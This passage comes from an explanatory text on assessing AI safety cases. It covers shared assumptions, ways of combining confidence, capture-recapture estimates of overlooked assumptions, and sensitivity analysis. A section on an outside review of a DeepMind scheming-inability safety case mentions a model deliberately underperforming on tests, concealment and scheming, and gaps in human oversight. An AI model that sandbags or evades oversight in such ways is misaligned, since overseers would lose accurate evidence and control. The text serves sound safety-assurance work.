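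This row would have been hard to spot on the merged list, where three people might have described the same assumption as "we tested the model thoroughly", "the filter covers its methods" and "it is only slightly better than the last one". The author should therefore ask what each entry depends on before filling in the table.

Some rows should cover people, tools and money. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team, budget and research may support a developer's monitoring, its revisions of the safety case and its procedure for taking the model offline. A cut to that budget could weaken all three.

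The author can also compare two columns. If their marks are nearly the same, the developer has two versions of one argument. The table is still only a proposal for AI safety cases, but filling it in takes little time once the interviews are done.

### Links that are easy to miss

A developer may use one benchmark to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, to show that it is no more capable than its predecessor, and to decide how closely to monitor it. If the benchmark is a poor guide to real attacks, all three conclusions are in doubt. One defeater in Barrett and colleagues' checklist is an unusually difficult proxy task, which a model could fail and still be dangerous. Another is circular evidence, such as when a developer cites a test to show that AI systems lack an ability, but the test's designers had assumed that they lack it.

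The legs may also share a threat model, a description of who might attack and how. If everyone has only organised criminals in mind, no leg covers a dishonest employee or an unskilled but persistent amateur. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking that the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. For example, an AI developer might assume that a customer's network will keep a misbehaving agent contained, while the network's engineers assume that the agent will behave.

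Arguments also often share the assumption that testing brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart listed this assumption for individual tests, but it often applies to a whole set of them. If the testers use the same prompts, tools and time limits in every test, they will probably keep missing the same abilities, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

The last link is a language model that acts as a judge, which developers use because people cannot read every answer. The same judge may score the tests for dangerous abilities, check that the model refuses harmful requests and flag suspicious customers. Using a different language model for each job helps less than it might seem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same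 tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Judges may share more or fewer errors than these programs did, but the study is a good reason not to assume that two judges are independent.

A check that uses no AI can break this link. For instance, a short conventional program can test whether a model retrieved the hidden text in a capture-the-flag exercise. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI components with simpler systems, including conventionally engineered ones, so that less depends on the AI. It acknowledges that this is difficult when the guard needs AI to interpret its surroundings.

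### When a claim needs every step

How much damage a shared assumption does depends on whether the arguments form a chain, where the claim needs all of them, or are legs, which each support the claim separately. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) call these complementary and alternative arguments, respectively.

Suppose an argument depends on two steps, and its author has 5% doubt about each. The argument fails if at least one step is wrong. If the two errors never occur together, the chance of failure is 5% + 5% = 10%. If they sometimes occur together, the sum counts those cases twice, so the true chance is lower. The sum of the doubts is therefore an upper bound on the chance of failure, however the steps are related.

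Multiplying the confidences gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which leaves 9.75% doubt. This is correct if the steps are independent, or if the author estimated the second confidence assuming that the first step holds. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes clear that adding the doubts does not require it.

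The seven-component part of a hacking safety case that Barrett and colleagues analysed illustrates both methods. Its overall claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. This required monitoring that detects the attack within a day, a revision of the safety case within another five days, and a shutdown within one more. Each of these three steps had evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. The seventh component was a side-claim linking the steps to the overall claim.

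For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components needs about 99.3%, whether we add the doubts or multiply the confidences. If the doubts are equal and add up to 5%, each is 5% ÷ 7 = 0.714%, which leaves 99.286% confidence in each component, compared with 99.270% by multiplication. The two methods nearly agree when doubts are small. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

The methods give different results when the doubts are larger. In an illustration with 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in detection, revision and shutdown, multiplication gives about 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so adding them guarantees no minimum level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is exactly right here even though the steps are not independent, because each figure is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. But the estimates must take account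 of the shared team and budget.

Both methods lower the result for every extra step that carries any doubt, so an author who spells out the argument carefully looks less confident than one who skips steps. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods in earlier work. They no longer recommend them for general use, but still find them useful as a warning that part of an argument needs another look.

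### When either of two legs would do

Now suppose the two 5% doubts belong to separate legs, either of which could support the claim alone. The claim loses its support only if both legs fail. If the legs are independent, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Suppose instead that 2 percentage points of each leg's doubt come from one shared assumption, and that the rest comes from causes that are independent of each other once the shared assumption holds. The chance that both legs fail is then:

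1. The shared assumption is false with probability 0.02, and both legs fail.
2. It is true with probability 0.98, and each leg can then fail only for its own reasons. Call the chance of this *x*.
3. Each leg has a total doubt of 0.05, so 0.02 + 0.98*x* = 0.05. This gives *x* = 0.03 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0306.
4. The chance that the shared assumption is true and both legs fail anyway is 0.98 × *x*², or about 0.0009.
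5. The total is 0.02 + 0.0009 = 0.0209, or about 2.1%.

This is more than eight times the figure for independent legs, although each leg on its own is as good as before. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared assumption. A third leg with the same weakness would reduce the chance of total failure only from 2.09% to 2.00%, while halving the doubt about the shared assumption would reduce it to about 1.1%. The developer would therefore do better to investigate that assumption than to write another argument.

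In a chain, where the claim needs both arguments, the same overlap reduces the risk. The chance of at least one failure would be 5% + 5% − 2.1% = 7.9%, compared with 9.75% if the arguments were independent. Authors therefore need to know whether two columns of the table are steps or legs before they can tell whether a shared row lowers or raises the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much depends on this, using three supporting claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

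| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| Chain, independent steps | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Legs that overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| Legs with independent doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating independence as a claim with its own confidence. If one leg of an argument gives 95% confidence and another gives 90%, together they give 99.5% when their doubts are independent. If the safety case's author is only 90% confident that the legs are different enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get about 89.5%. This seems too harsh, because the stronger leg alone gives 95%, as does their own formula for complete overlap. But they are right that the case for independence needs its own evidence.

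### What a second leg adds

Bloomfield and Littlewood distinguished two reasons to doubt a leg of an argument. Its evidence may be too weak, or an assumption behind it may be false. For example, 4,603 tests without a failure can give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. This assumes, among other things, that the tests represent real use. If the engineers are 99% sure of their assumptions, doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. Further tests can reduce the doubt that comes from limited evidence, but not the doubt about the assumptions.

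Adding a second leg to the argument is one way to deal with that remaining doubt. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's main example, each leg's evidence leaves 10% doubt, and its assumption has a 10% chance of being false. They cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumption is false, so one leg gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. They also suppose that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so the confidence from two legs is 0.9 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false.

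If *r* is 1%, as it would be for independent assumptions, the confidence rises to 89.1%. If *r* is 5%, it rises only to 85.5%. If the two assumptions always fail together, *r* is 10% and the second leg adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence, because engineers who find one assumption false may conclude that they do not understand the system well and start to doubt the others. Choosing legs whose assumptions rarely fail together might be possible, but the two expect such legs to need more evidence.

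Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a more detailed model, in which two legs supported the claim that a safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal verification that the software met its specification. Either leg could mislead, because the test oracle, which decides whether the system passed each test, might overlook failures, and the specification might be wrong. Littlewood and Wright linked these doubts in a Bayesian network, a model that shows how the probability of one thing depends on others, and tried different beliefs that an expert might hold.

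| Result of using both legs | Doubt with testing alone | Doubt with verification alone | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less doubt | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Slightly less doubt | 7.4% | 12% | 6.2% |
| More doubt than with testing alone | 0.04% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from the link between doubts about the oracle and doubts about the specification. In both rows, the chance that both were wrong was 10%. If the doubts had been independent, it would have been 17.5% in the first row and 4% in the second. Littlewood and Wright describe the link in the first row as positive, but their figures make it negative. Other inputs also differed between the rows.

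The third row seems paradoxical, since the evidence from both legs was favourable. The imagined expert thought there was only about a 1% chance that the software was faultless, so if the specification was right, verification would almost certainly have found a fault. In the model, the software always passed verification if the specification was wrong. A pass therefore raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believed that a wrong specification usually meant a bad oracle, so the clean test results became less convincing.

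Littlewood and Wright found the example by searching through possible values, and some of these, such as near certainty at the start that the specification is correct, look unrealistic. They do not claim that real experts would reason this way. But the mechanism could matter for AI. If a judge finds no dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations with a model that most experts expected to misbehave occasionally, those experts may start to doubt the judge. They should then also trust it less in any other leg that relies on it.

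### Using the table without numbers

One objection is that nobody knows whether a shared assumption accounts for 2 points of doubt or 20. Bloomfield and Littlewood call finding values for their formulas a "huge difficulty". Two decades later, Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in one of their examples were "plucked from the air".

Bad formulas can add to the problem. Graydon and Holloway, whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and showed that small changes to published examples could produce absurd results. In one example, confidence that the engineers had listed every hazard fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything, and that their own formula would give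 almost zero. Their reply addresses this example but does not supply the missing probabilities.

The table does not need them. Somebody in the company can say whether the monitoring staff built their filter from the test results. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the relationships between claims can matter more than the values, and that trying out different values helps people understand those relationships.

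Whatever the other numbers in the table are, the chance that two legs fail together is at least the chance that an assumption they both need is false. If nobody in the company would put the chance that testing missed an important ability below 10%, adding more legs that depend on that testing can't bring the chance of total failure below 10%. If every leg fails, the claim might still be true, but the safety case would not have shown it.

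The number of marks in a row is only a rough guide to the assumption's importance, because an assumption with a single mark can still break a chain. The table also lists only assumptions that somebody has named, and reviewers with similar training may all miss the same ones.

In the running example, the developer could start with the row that has three marks by asking another team, with different tools and more time, to try to get more capability out of the model. The monitoring staff could also rebuild their filter from records of real attacks. If the new filter worked regardless of what the tests had missed, the author could erase one of the marks.

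## Estimating what every contributor has missed

A blind spot is an assumption that matters to the conclusion but that no contributor has stated. People can't list their own blind spots, but the lists they do write may help estimate how many there are. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest but can catch only some of them. Software engineers adopted their method, capture-recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Applying it to the assumptions behind an AI safety case is only a proposal.

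### Two lists and their overlap

To estimate the size of an animal population, a biologist catches some animals, marks them and releases them. Once they have mixed with the others, she catches a second group and counts the marked animals. If three quarters of the second group are marked, she infers that her first catch was about three quarters of the population. In general, if she catches *n*₁ animals and then *n*₂, and *m* of the second group are marked, she estimates the population at *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

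In a software inspection, two people read the same document separately and list its faults, and a fault on both lists counts as a recapture. Suppose the developer in the running example asks two reviewers to list the assumptions behind its safety case. Each lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32. The lists contain 24 + 24 − 18 = 30 different assumptions, so only two seem to be missing, and the author might well decide to stop looking.

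The estimate depends heavily on who merges the lists. If that person accepted only 15 of the 18 matches, the estimate would rise to about 38, and five assumptions would seem to be missing. The interviewer should therefore settle the matches before anyone calculates a total. The reviewers also have to work separately, because comparing notes would give them more entries in common and make them look more thorough than they are.

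### Why the estimate is often too low

The formula assumes that every item is equally easy to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) identifies this as the assumption that needs most attention, since some faults are much harder to spot than others.

Suppose the safety case really has 40 assumptions behind it. Each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any one of the 20 easy assumptions and a 70% chance of missing any one of the 20 hard ones. On average, the lists then look like this:

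| | 20 easy | 20 hard | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer lists | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Both reviewers list | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Neither reviewer lists | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10 |

These are the same two lists as before, with 24 entries each and 18 in common. But ten assumptions are missing from both lists, five times the estimate, and nearly all of them are hard.

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model of separately written programs explains the gap. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapted their reasoning to people looking for faults. Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular assumption.

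1. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that assumption with probability θ².
2. The chance that both miss an assumption picked at random is the average of θ² over the whole list. Here it is (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 0.25.
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average of θ is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. Both values of θ lie 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09.
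4. The total is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and a quarter of 40 is 10.

If every assumption were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the two reviewers would both miss only 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 assumptions. The other 3.6 come from differences in difficulty. An assumption that one reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the other reviewer has probably missed it too, even if they work separately.

The same differences increase the overlap. The probability that both reviewers list an assumption is 0.6² + 0.09 = 0.45, which gives the 18 matches. Without the variance of 0.09, there would be 14.4 matches, and the formula would correctly give 24 × 24 ÷ 14.4 = 40. The error is dangerous because the more the assumptions vary in difficulty, the more of them both reviewers miss and the more complete their lists look.

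### Programs written apart, with the same faults

The best-known evidence that people who work apart make the same mistakes also comes from programming. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. This helps most if the versions rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification and were told not to discuss them. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

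Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. When Knight and Leveson first examined the shared faults, each one occurred in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of this type of software made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

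Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single problem and does not prove that voting is useless. Writing a program also differs from listing assumptions. But the cosine fault resembles a blind spot. To those four programmers, comparing cosines was probably just the way to compare angles, and none of them would have thought to list it as an assumption.

### More reviewers, or different ones

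Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections of eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known faults. The inspectors were professionals at a NASA centre. The researchers combined them into imaginary teams of two to six people and compared the estimated fault totals with the true ones. Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no formula met the researchers' standard of a typical error below 20% and no wild overestimates.

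With four or more inspectors, the formulas that allow for some items being harder to find than others performed best. Briand and colleagues recommend one of these, the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of items that anyone found and adds (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* of those that only one inspector found, where *k* is the number of inspectors. The idea is that if many items are on only one list, more are probably on none.

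The two reviewers above have 12 assumptions that appear on only one list, so the jackknife gives a total of 30 + 12 ÷ 2 = 36. This is still below the true total of 40, but closer than the first estimate. Four reviewers with the same chances of missing things would together list about 35 assumptions on average, with about eight on only one list, and the jackknife would give 41. The estimated number missed would then be six, compared with an actual number of about five.

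Real faults may behave differently from the ones that researchers plant in a document. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* describes a test on student projects with naturally occurring faults. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again. A safety case's author could use them to decide whether to arrange another review, without reporting the estimated total. Asking reviewers what share of the faults they think they found may also help. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero, although a guess is hard for others to check.

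Another way to measure what reviewers miss, proposed by the programmer Harlan Mills in 1972, is to plant items for them to find. Whoever wrote the safety case could delete ten known assumptions from the reviewers' copy. If the reviewers put back six, they probably find about 60% of assumptions of that kind. The usual objection is that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Deleted assumptions would have the same weakness because somebody had already thought of them.

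Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less and less. In the example, a third reviewer would reduce the number of missing assumptions from 10 to about 7, and it would take six to reduce it to between 2 and 3. Littlewood and colleagues recommend mixing methods instead. They used data on students who had looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. Some students checked the code and others tested how the program behaved. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another escaped 78% of the checkers and 19% of the testers. From these figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that each pair of people would miss:

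| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although the testers were the weaker group. On the second program, the pair did better than independent reviewers would have, because the faults that were hard for one group were often easy for the other.

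However, the estimate can be too high when reviewers have different strengths. Suppose the second reviewer in the example comes from another field and finds the 20 hard assumptions easy and the 20 easy ones hard. Together the two would miss only about 3 of the 40. But their lists would share only about 11 assumptions, so the simple formula would give a total of 53, with 16 apparently missing. A small overlap may therefore mean either that the reviewers missed many assumptions or that the developer chose reviewers whose strengths complement each other.

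### The belief that the Nimrod was safe

No formula can detect an assumption that every reviewer would miss every time. If the safety case had ten more such assumptions, the two lists, their overlap and the estimate would be the same.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for a Ministry of Defence project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, cite the crash as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when people only try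 to prove a claim.

If an interviewer had asked all three organisations for their assumptions, they might well have given careful lists that largely overlapped. Probably none of the lists would have included the belief that the Nimrod was safe, because all three organisations were working towards that conclusion. To find an assumption like that, a developer needs someone whose task is to argue that the conclusion is false.

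### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) describes an attempt to do this for an AI model. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with the 27 programs.

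They reviewed the safety case that the RobotCorp trial later started from. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 to argue, from two main premises, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The first premise is that a model could do so only if it were both highly skilled at concealment and aware of its situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

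Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months (about four person-months in total). They first studied how to build and check structured arguments. Then each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. Many of the problems they later worked out in detail were already visible in these combined doubts, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them.

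At the end, the team reread its first lists and found significant points that the structured review had not developed. One was that the safety case covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that it treated this ability as something a model either has or lacks. A review team should keep its first lists, because reviewers can lose early observations when they move to a more systematic method.

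The team did not report how many first doubts came from more than one reviewer, so nobody can use them for a capture-recapture estimate. Future teams could easily record this, but they would have to interpret the overlap with care. All six of this team's reviewers had studied the same method the week before, which may have led them to the same doubts.

#### What the safety case left out

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was about the model alone or the model together with its memory, its tools and the software that connects them. They also could not tell who would use the system, because "internal deployment" could mean within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The safety case did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100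 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

They then drew their own model of the system, with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the people who review the results, the memory, the access controls and the monitoring. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. This matters because a language model can learn about its situation from its instructions, memory and tools, even if it shows little awareness in a test without them.

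The team also independently worked out how the system might cause severe harm, and some of the routes required no scheming. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves a faulty change, and a cloud service that hospitals and airlines depend on goes down. In another, staff gradually hand so much work to AI that they can no longer tell when something has gone wrong. If these routes are realistic, a model could cause severe harm without either of the abilities in the first premise.

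#### The unsupported premises

The first premise assumes that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at concealment to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind said it supported this assumption with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees had worked in the past.

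The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in Britain alone at around $2 billion. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike contradicts the premise directly. A harmful change that gets through ordinary checks by accident could also get through on purpose, so the examples are relevant even if Google DeepMind replies that both were accidents and that its safety case is about deliberate sabotage.

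The reviewers also read the sources behind the claim that a model needs at least a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. They thought these showed that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that the chosen level is the minimum for severe harm. They judged the test results to be moderately good evidence that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the abilities in real use.

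#### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Writing one forces reviewers to connect their separate doubts and support them with evidence. The team brainstormed several counter-cases and developed three.

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support the claim. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and some of the tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. The claim is also about what the model is unable to do, while tests show what it does. The reviewers add that safety engineers in other industries do not accept behavioural tests alone as sufficient evidence when a failure could be catastrophic.

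The second concerns human oversight. The safety case did not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they can step in, or who can shut it down. An AI is harder to oversee than an employee because it works faster, produces more than people can read, and may have many copies making the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. If AI writes some of the monitoring software too, the oversight depends partly on the AI it is supposed to check.

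The third argues that a safety case needs evidence about the company as well as the product. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Somebody has to check that the testing software works, that managers will not weaken the controls under commercial pressure, and that staff are competent. Aviation and nuclear power require such evidence alongside product tests.

#### How much the review can show

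The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent much of their effort recreating material the company may already have had, such as a description of the system. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. They also could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research, and they acknowledge that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

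The reviewers still noticed that the safety case did not explain "internal deployment", an omission that outsiders are well placed to spot. The people who wrote the safety case presumably knew what they meant by the term, so they had no reason to notice the omission. Nobody knows how much the reviewers missed, because no second team has reviewed the same document separately for comparison.

### Language models as extra reviewers

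Four person-months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year, whereas a language model can process a safety case in minutes. Gohar and Lutz ran an early test with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams and one for the battery of a small drone. Human analysts had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. The model received one claim at a time, with no description of the system.

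The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. For the drone, it also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had not thought of. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones. The model missed 17 defeaters, which tended to be those that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim at CERN said that the system would respond to the loss of a certain signal. An analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to watch, but the model did not raise that doubt.

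Other studies leave the main question open. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, gave a newer model high marks on 22 questions, but these tested whether it knew a notation for defeaters, which doesn't show that it can find a flaw in a real safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such methods promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), nobody had yet explored using language models to automate the review of safety cases. Researchers have since begun to automate the grading of defeaters that language models write, as in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would very probably match more of the analysts'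 defeaters, but somebody would have to test whether they have also become better at questioning unstated assumptions.

Several models may not replace several independent reviewers, because models share errors in tasks besides programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

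The figure gives a sense of the risk, though forecasting is a different task from listing assumptions. Suppose two models each list 24 of the 40 assumptions in the example, and their misses also have a correlation of 0.77. They would share about 22 assumptions and both miss about 14. The capture-recapture estimate of the total would be about 26, which is how many they had listed between them, so no assumptions would seem to be missing.

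Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. A developer that uses a language model as a reviewer should therefore at least choose one from another company. It should also wait to use the model until the human reviewers have finished their own lists, because people who read the model's list first may not look beyond it. The model's entries can then go on the merged list with everyone else's, but the interviewer should leave them out of the capture-recapture estimate.

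### Reviewers inside the company

Much of what the DeepMind reviewers could not find out is common knowledge inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station at large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which Barrett and colleagues call the closest earlier work to their own.

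OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An embedded reviewer can ask which teams use a model, watch how they respond to an alert, and read documents the company would not publish. This should help most with assumptions outsiders can only guess at, such as how human oversight works in practice. But a reviewer who spends months with the staff may come to share their beliefs. Those who agree on the scope of a review also assume they know where the problems are. And since METR now works inside both companies, anything its staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

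An outsider like those in the DeepMind review knows less but shares fewer of the company's habits. The two 2026 arrangements are too new to show which type of reviewer finds more, but the railway experiment suggests that a developer should have one of each.

In the running example, an embedded reviewer might discover that the monitoring staff do not work at weekends. An outsider who runs a hospital's computer network might notice that all four teams had counted only the attacked organisation's losses and left out the harm to its patients.

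## Varying the numbers in the model

Many entries on the merged list are parameter assumptions, such as the 100 attacks a year in the running example. The list doesn't show how much an error in one of these numbers would matter. Parametric analysis can help with this by varying the numbers in a fixed model to see how far the result moves and which numbers move it. These are separate questions, although modellers often confuse them, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). An uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain the result is, while a sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible. The uncertainty analysis should come first, because the modeller has to estimate the uncertainty before dividing it among the inputs.

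### Giving each quantity a range

The added loss in the running example is the number of attacks, times the rise in the success rate, times the loss per successful attack: 100 × 0.02 × $1 million = $2 million. The analyst varies the rise of 2 percentage points rather than the two success rates, because the evaluation team calculated its 12% rate with the model from the incident response team's 10% rate without it. If the analyst varied the two rates separately, the rate without the model would sometimes be higher than the rate with it, which would imply that the model hinders attackers.

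Each team then gives a 90% range, meaning it sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Suppose the ranges are 50 to 200 attacks, a rise of 1 to 4 percentage points, and a loss of $0.33 million to $3 million per successful attack.

The analyst also has to decide how likely the values in each range are. A lognormal distribution suits these ranges, which run from half the best estimate to double it, or from a third of it to triple. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It can never be negative, and it is as likely to be less than half its median as more than double.

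### Varying one at a time

The simplest test is to move one quantity to each end of its range while keeping the others at their best estimates.

| Quantity | 90% range | Added loss at the low end | Added loss at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 50 to 200 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Rise in success rate | 1 to 4 points | $1 million | $4 million |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.33 million to $3 million | $0.67 million | $6 million |

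The table is easy to read because it changes only one quantity at a time, so any change in the result must come from that quantity. The loss per attack affects the result most. The added loss never exceeds $6 million in the table, so it seems unlikely to exceed the $10 million limit.

But if there are 200 attacks and each success costs $3 million, the added loss is 200 × 0.02 × $3 million = $12 million, which is over the limit. In the table, raising the number of attacks alone added $2 million, and raising the loss per successful attack alone added $4 million. Adding both increases to the original $2 million gives only $8 million. The other $4 million is an interaction, the extra effect of changing two inputs together.

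Interactions between inputs can completely hide one input's effect. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) compares methods on a small model, *Y* = *X*₁² + *X*₂*X*₃ + *X*₄. If the analyst holds *X*₃ at zero while varying *X*₂, *Y* does not change, and *X*₂ looks irrelevant.

Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* proves this geometrically. If three inputs each have a range, their possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who varies one input at a time stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball occupies about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball occupies only 0.25% of the space.

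Varying one input at a time is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third of them analysed sensitivity this way. The method is adequate for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect whatever the others are, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) notes that risk models can be so large and slow to run that analysts vary one parameter at a time. Computing time is not a constraint in the running example, which has three inputs and one line of arithmetic.

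### Varying everything at once

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. One run might have 140 attacks, a rise of 1.5 points and a loss of $2 million per success, which makes $4.2 million. The next might have 80 attacks, a rise of 3 points and a loss of $0.5 million per success, which makes $1.2 million. Extreme values occur together only as often as the distributions imply.

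With independent lognormal inputs, the analyst can also find the answer on paper:

1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the added loss is then a sum of three normal quantities, so the added loss is itself lognormal. Its median is the product of the three medians, $2 million.
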